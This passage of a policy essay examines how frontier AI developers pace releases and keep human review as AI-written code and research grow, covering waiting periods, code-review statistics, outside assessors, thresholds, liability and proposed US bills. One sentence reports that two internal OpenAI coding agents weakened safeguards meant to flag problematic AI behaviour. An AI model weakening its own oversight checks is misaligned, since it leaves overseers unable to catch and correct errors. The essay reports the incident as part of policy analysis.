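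Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much time these measures would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

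| Measure | Lifland: fully automated AI research | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. The waiting periods also have limited effects because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same underlying model, so they are not independent.

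Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

These are fair criticisms of the delay as a way to slow AI development. They matter less if the aim is better safeguards, because 100 more people working on alignment for six weeks could be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later than they otherwise would. Whether that work helps will depend on what the company changes before training begins.

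Anthropic accepted the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when a company might be expected to avoid bad news. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or valued the reputation it would bring. The episode shows that a developer can slow down briefly under competition, but it doesn't show that the developer would do so if a delay threatened its position.

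The first version of Claude is an older example. According to CFR's transcript, Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic delayed the model's release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was.

### AI-written code and research

Staff who review work inside an AI developer face a volume problem more like a bank's. AI agents write code and run experiments faster than staff can read the results, so the cost of checking everything rises quickly.

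EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase does not measure capability alone.

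The figures are weaker evidence that OpenAI has removed human review, because a person can still check work an agent did unaided before anyone uses it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) stressed that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. But people who judge only the results may miss mistakes in the experiments that produced them.

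The median OpenAI researcher said, in answer to a hypothetical survey question, that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep AI agents. Requiring a person to approve every step would remove much of the agents' benefit, so companies have a strong reason to review only some of the work.

The clearest measurements of code review come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of an ordinary mid-sized software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

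The firm reached its target after ten months. By then the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
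| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

People reviewed about 2.4 times as many code requests as before, because the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and they reviewed 68% of it. But the number of requests that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. Automatic decisions and nominal review probably both increased, though an approval without comment can follow a careful reading.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. This suggests that much of the lost review was not catching serious errors, or that AI reviewers were catching them instead. However, these measures miss undiscovered security flaws and code that becomes harder to maintain.

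In the study, developers' growing use of AI produced more code than reviewers could handle, which suggests that high output alone can erode review. The study does not examine competition, and it provides little evidence about firm size because it covers only one firm. That firm's engineers could use AI tools without spending limits, so the change may be larger than at a typical company.

In a survey of developers in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent AI users said that generative AI had not reduced the time they spent on code reviews.

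Under the break-even rule, a frontier developer's changes to monitoring software and other safeguards should be among the last to lose pre-decision review, because one uncaught mistake there can hide other errors and make later checks less reliable. OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

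OpenAI also appears to have put more effort into safety. By its own count, its work on safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September. More safety research does not necessarily mean more human review of code, but it could make that review more effective.

### What firms that use a model still have to check

A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities but does not know how often the model will be wrong about a particular bank's borrowers. The bank can measure that error rate but cannot inspect how the developer trained the model. Neither firm's checks replace the other's, but each firm may be tempted to rely on the other's. In the Bank of England's latest survey, most financial firms already relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about the safety of third-party systems.

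Frequent releases make this worse for small firms, because a firm may need to repeat the roughly 3,000 audits that show an error rate below 0.1% whenever the developer replaces the model. If a new version arrives every two months, the firm with 50,000 decisions a year spends about a third of that time collecting enough cases. A firm with 5,000 needs seven months, so each new version arrives before it finishes. Small firms may therefore be unable to remove review safely even when large firms using the same model can.

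Developers could help by keeping old model versions available for longer and announcing changes in advance. Small firms that make similar decisions could also pool their audits. Without such arrangements, a small firm should keep human review for longer or automate only cases where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed.

### Outside assessors

Outside assessors can discover whether a developer's own checks are nominal. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each working within an agreed scope. The organisations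 publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are stronger than a company's own assurance that it has tested a model. An assessor inside the company can see whether staff had enough time to test it and whether managers acted on the results. But the assessors cannot stop a release, so this is a form of audit rather than human review. The agreements are also voluntary, and a company that fell behind its rivals could offer narrower ones next time. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at all frontier companies, which would remove the temptation to narrow the agreements.

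The racing model gives assessors a reason to be careful about what they publish. Reports on each company's AI capabilities could intensify the race, because in most versions of the model, teams take less care when they know more about each other's capabilities. Reports on safeguards could instead reassure a developer that its rivals have not cut corners, although the model does not examine this. OpenAI has proposed that companies publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their own AI development. These indicators would help governments anticipate danger, but could also alarm a rival into moving faster.

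Models also become harder to assess as they improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In the break-even rule, this raises F, the fixed cost of knowing that a system is safe enough to run without review.

### Thresholds by staff, decision volume and possible harm

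Governments must decide which firms an oversight rule should cover. Consider three hypothetical firms that make automatic decisions.

| Firm | Staff | Decisions a year | Worst harm from one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing retailer that automates refunds | 5,000 | 2 million | $1 million |
| Online lender | 20 | 3 million | $50 million |
| Supplier of dosing software to hospitals | 20 | 40,000 | $500 million |

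A threshold of 250 employees is easy to check and spares small firms the fixed cost of compliance. But it covers only the retailer, which is the least dangerous of the three. It also gives other firms a reason to stay small or to move their automatic decisions into a small subsidiary.

A threshold of one million decisions covers the retailer and the lender. Its advantage is that it targets high-volume firms, which gain most from removing review and can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. However, it misses the dosing software, and a firm could stay below the limit by dividing its decisions among several companies. It also makes little sense for a frontier release, which is a single decision with very wide effects.

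A threshold of $10 million in possible harm covers the lender and the dosing supplier, the two firms that most need oversight. But possible harm is hard to measure, because firms would have an incentive to give low estimates and nobody knows the worst harm that a new AI model could do. A regulator could start with simple categories, such as decisions about medical treatment, and use volume as a second test for smaller harms that add up.

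The computing power used to train a frontier model is a common proxy for the harm it could do, because it is known before release. The proxy becomes less reliable as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law, developers of models above a computing threshold must publish a safety framework if their yearly revenue is also over $500 million.

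It is hard to compare smaller developers' safety practices with those of large ones. Some smaller developers may publish a framework voluntarily, but one that doesn't may have weak checks or may have no duty to describe them. The same problem arises with small platforms, which don't have to report their moderation decisions in the EU. A duty to publish a short, standard account of tests and staffing would cost small developers much less than a full framework, and would show whether they check less.

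### Liability and mandatory checks

Liability makes the developer pay for more of the harm. In the earlier release example, the developer skipped a $210 million check because it would pay only $10 billion of a $100 billion disaster. If it had to pay more than $17.5 billion, it would run the check. The government would not need to know which check is best, because the developer would have a reason to find out.

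Liability is unreliable if the developer cannot pay for the harm it causes. If the judgment-proof reasoning holds, a developer worth $5 billion would reject any check of this kind costing more than $60 million, however large the harm to others. Victims may also struggle to prove which model caused their loss, and a court cannot reverse a catastrophe. Liability therefore suits harms that are large enough to matter to the developer and that it can afford to compensate.

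Mandatory checks remove much of the cost that competition adds to checking. If every developer must spend two weeks on the same test, none loses $200 million to a faster rival. The check then costs each developer $10 million and saves it $120 million on average, so even a selfish developer could support the rule. The SEC's ban on unchecked access to stock exchanges worked in a similar way.

Requiring human review of every ordinary decision would be much harder to justify. In the earlier example, each $4 review prevents only $1.80 of loss to the firm, so it benefits society only if each error also does more than about $183 of harm to outsiders. Firms could also save money by complying in name only, giving reviewers too little time to check decisions properly. Planted errors and random audits would test whether reviewers notice errors.

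Mandatory checks on releases also depend on good judgement by the government. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants rules to block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Lifland doubts that this is the best way to slow development, and expects judgements to be disputed because the science of measuring risk is still weak. But he supports giving the government power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

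Foreign rivals also make oversight difficult. A two-week check would use up little of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers, but four a year, one after another, would use up about two months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, and therefore probably an international agreement.

### Agreements among rivals and the bills in Congress

Rival developers could agree to slow down without waiting for a law. They know the technology and could act quickly. In the racing model, such an agreement could let the teams escape the dangerous equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest building trust or merging projects.

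In September 2026, a coordinated slowdown briefly looked possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress, and *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. But a public statement is a weak commitment, because each company would gain by continuing at full speed while the others slowed down, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

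Such agreements can also hurt customers, because companies that jointly delay new products face less pressure to cut prices or improve the products they already sell. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) notes that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

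A narrow agreement is easier to defend than a general slowdown. Companies could, without discussing prices or release dates, agree on a minimum set of tests, publish the terms, and let a government agency confirm that they had run the tests. Smaller developers should be able to afford to join, or large firms could use the agreement to keep them out.

A law would avoid some of these problems because the government would set the pace instead of the competitors. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that were still before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

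| Proposal | Main difference | Closest policy in the comparison above |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Outside evaluation with a power to block |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before an advanced model is released | Mandatory check before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some harm | Mandatory assessors combined with liability |

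The MONITOR Act would do most to stop developers from gaining an advantage by skipping a release check, but a slow or mistaken regulator would also do more harm under it. The FRONTIER Act would leave more room to adapt as tests improve, though developers would be less certain what they had to do. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal work before release, including training, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed unaided doubled in seven months, so a rule specifying exactly which work a person must check could be out of date before it took effect.
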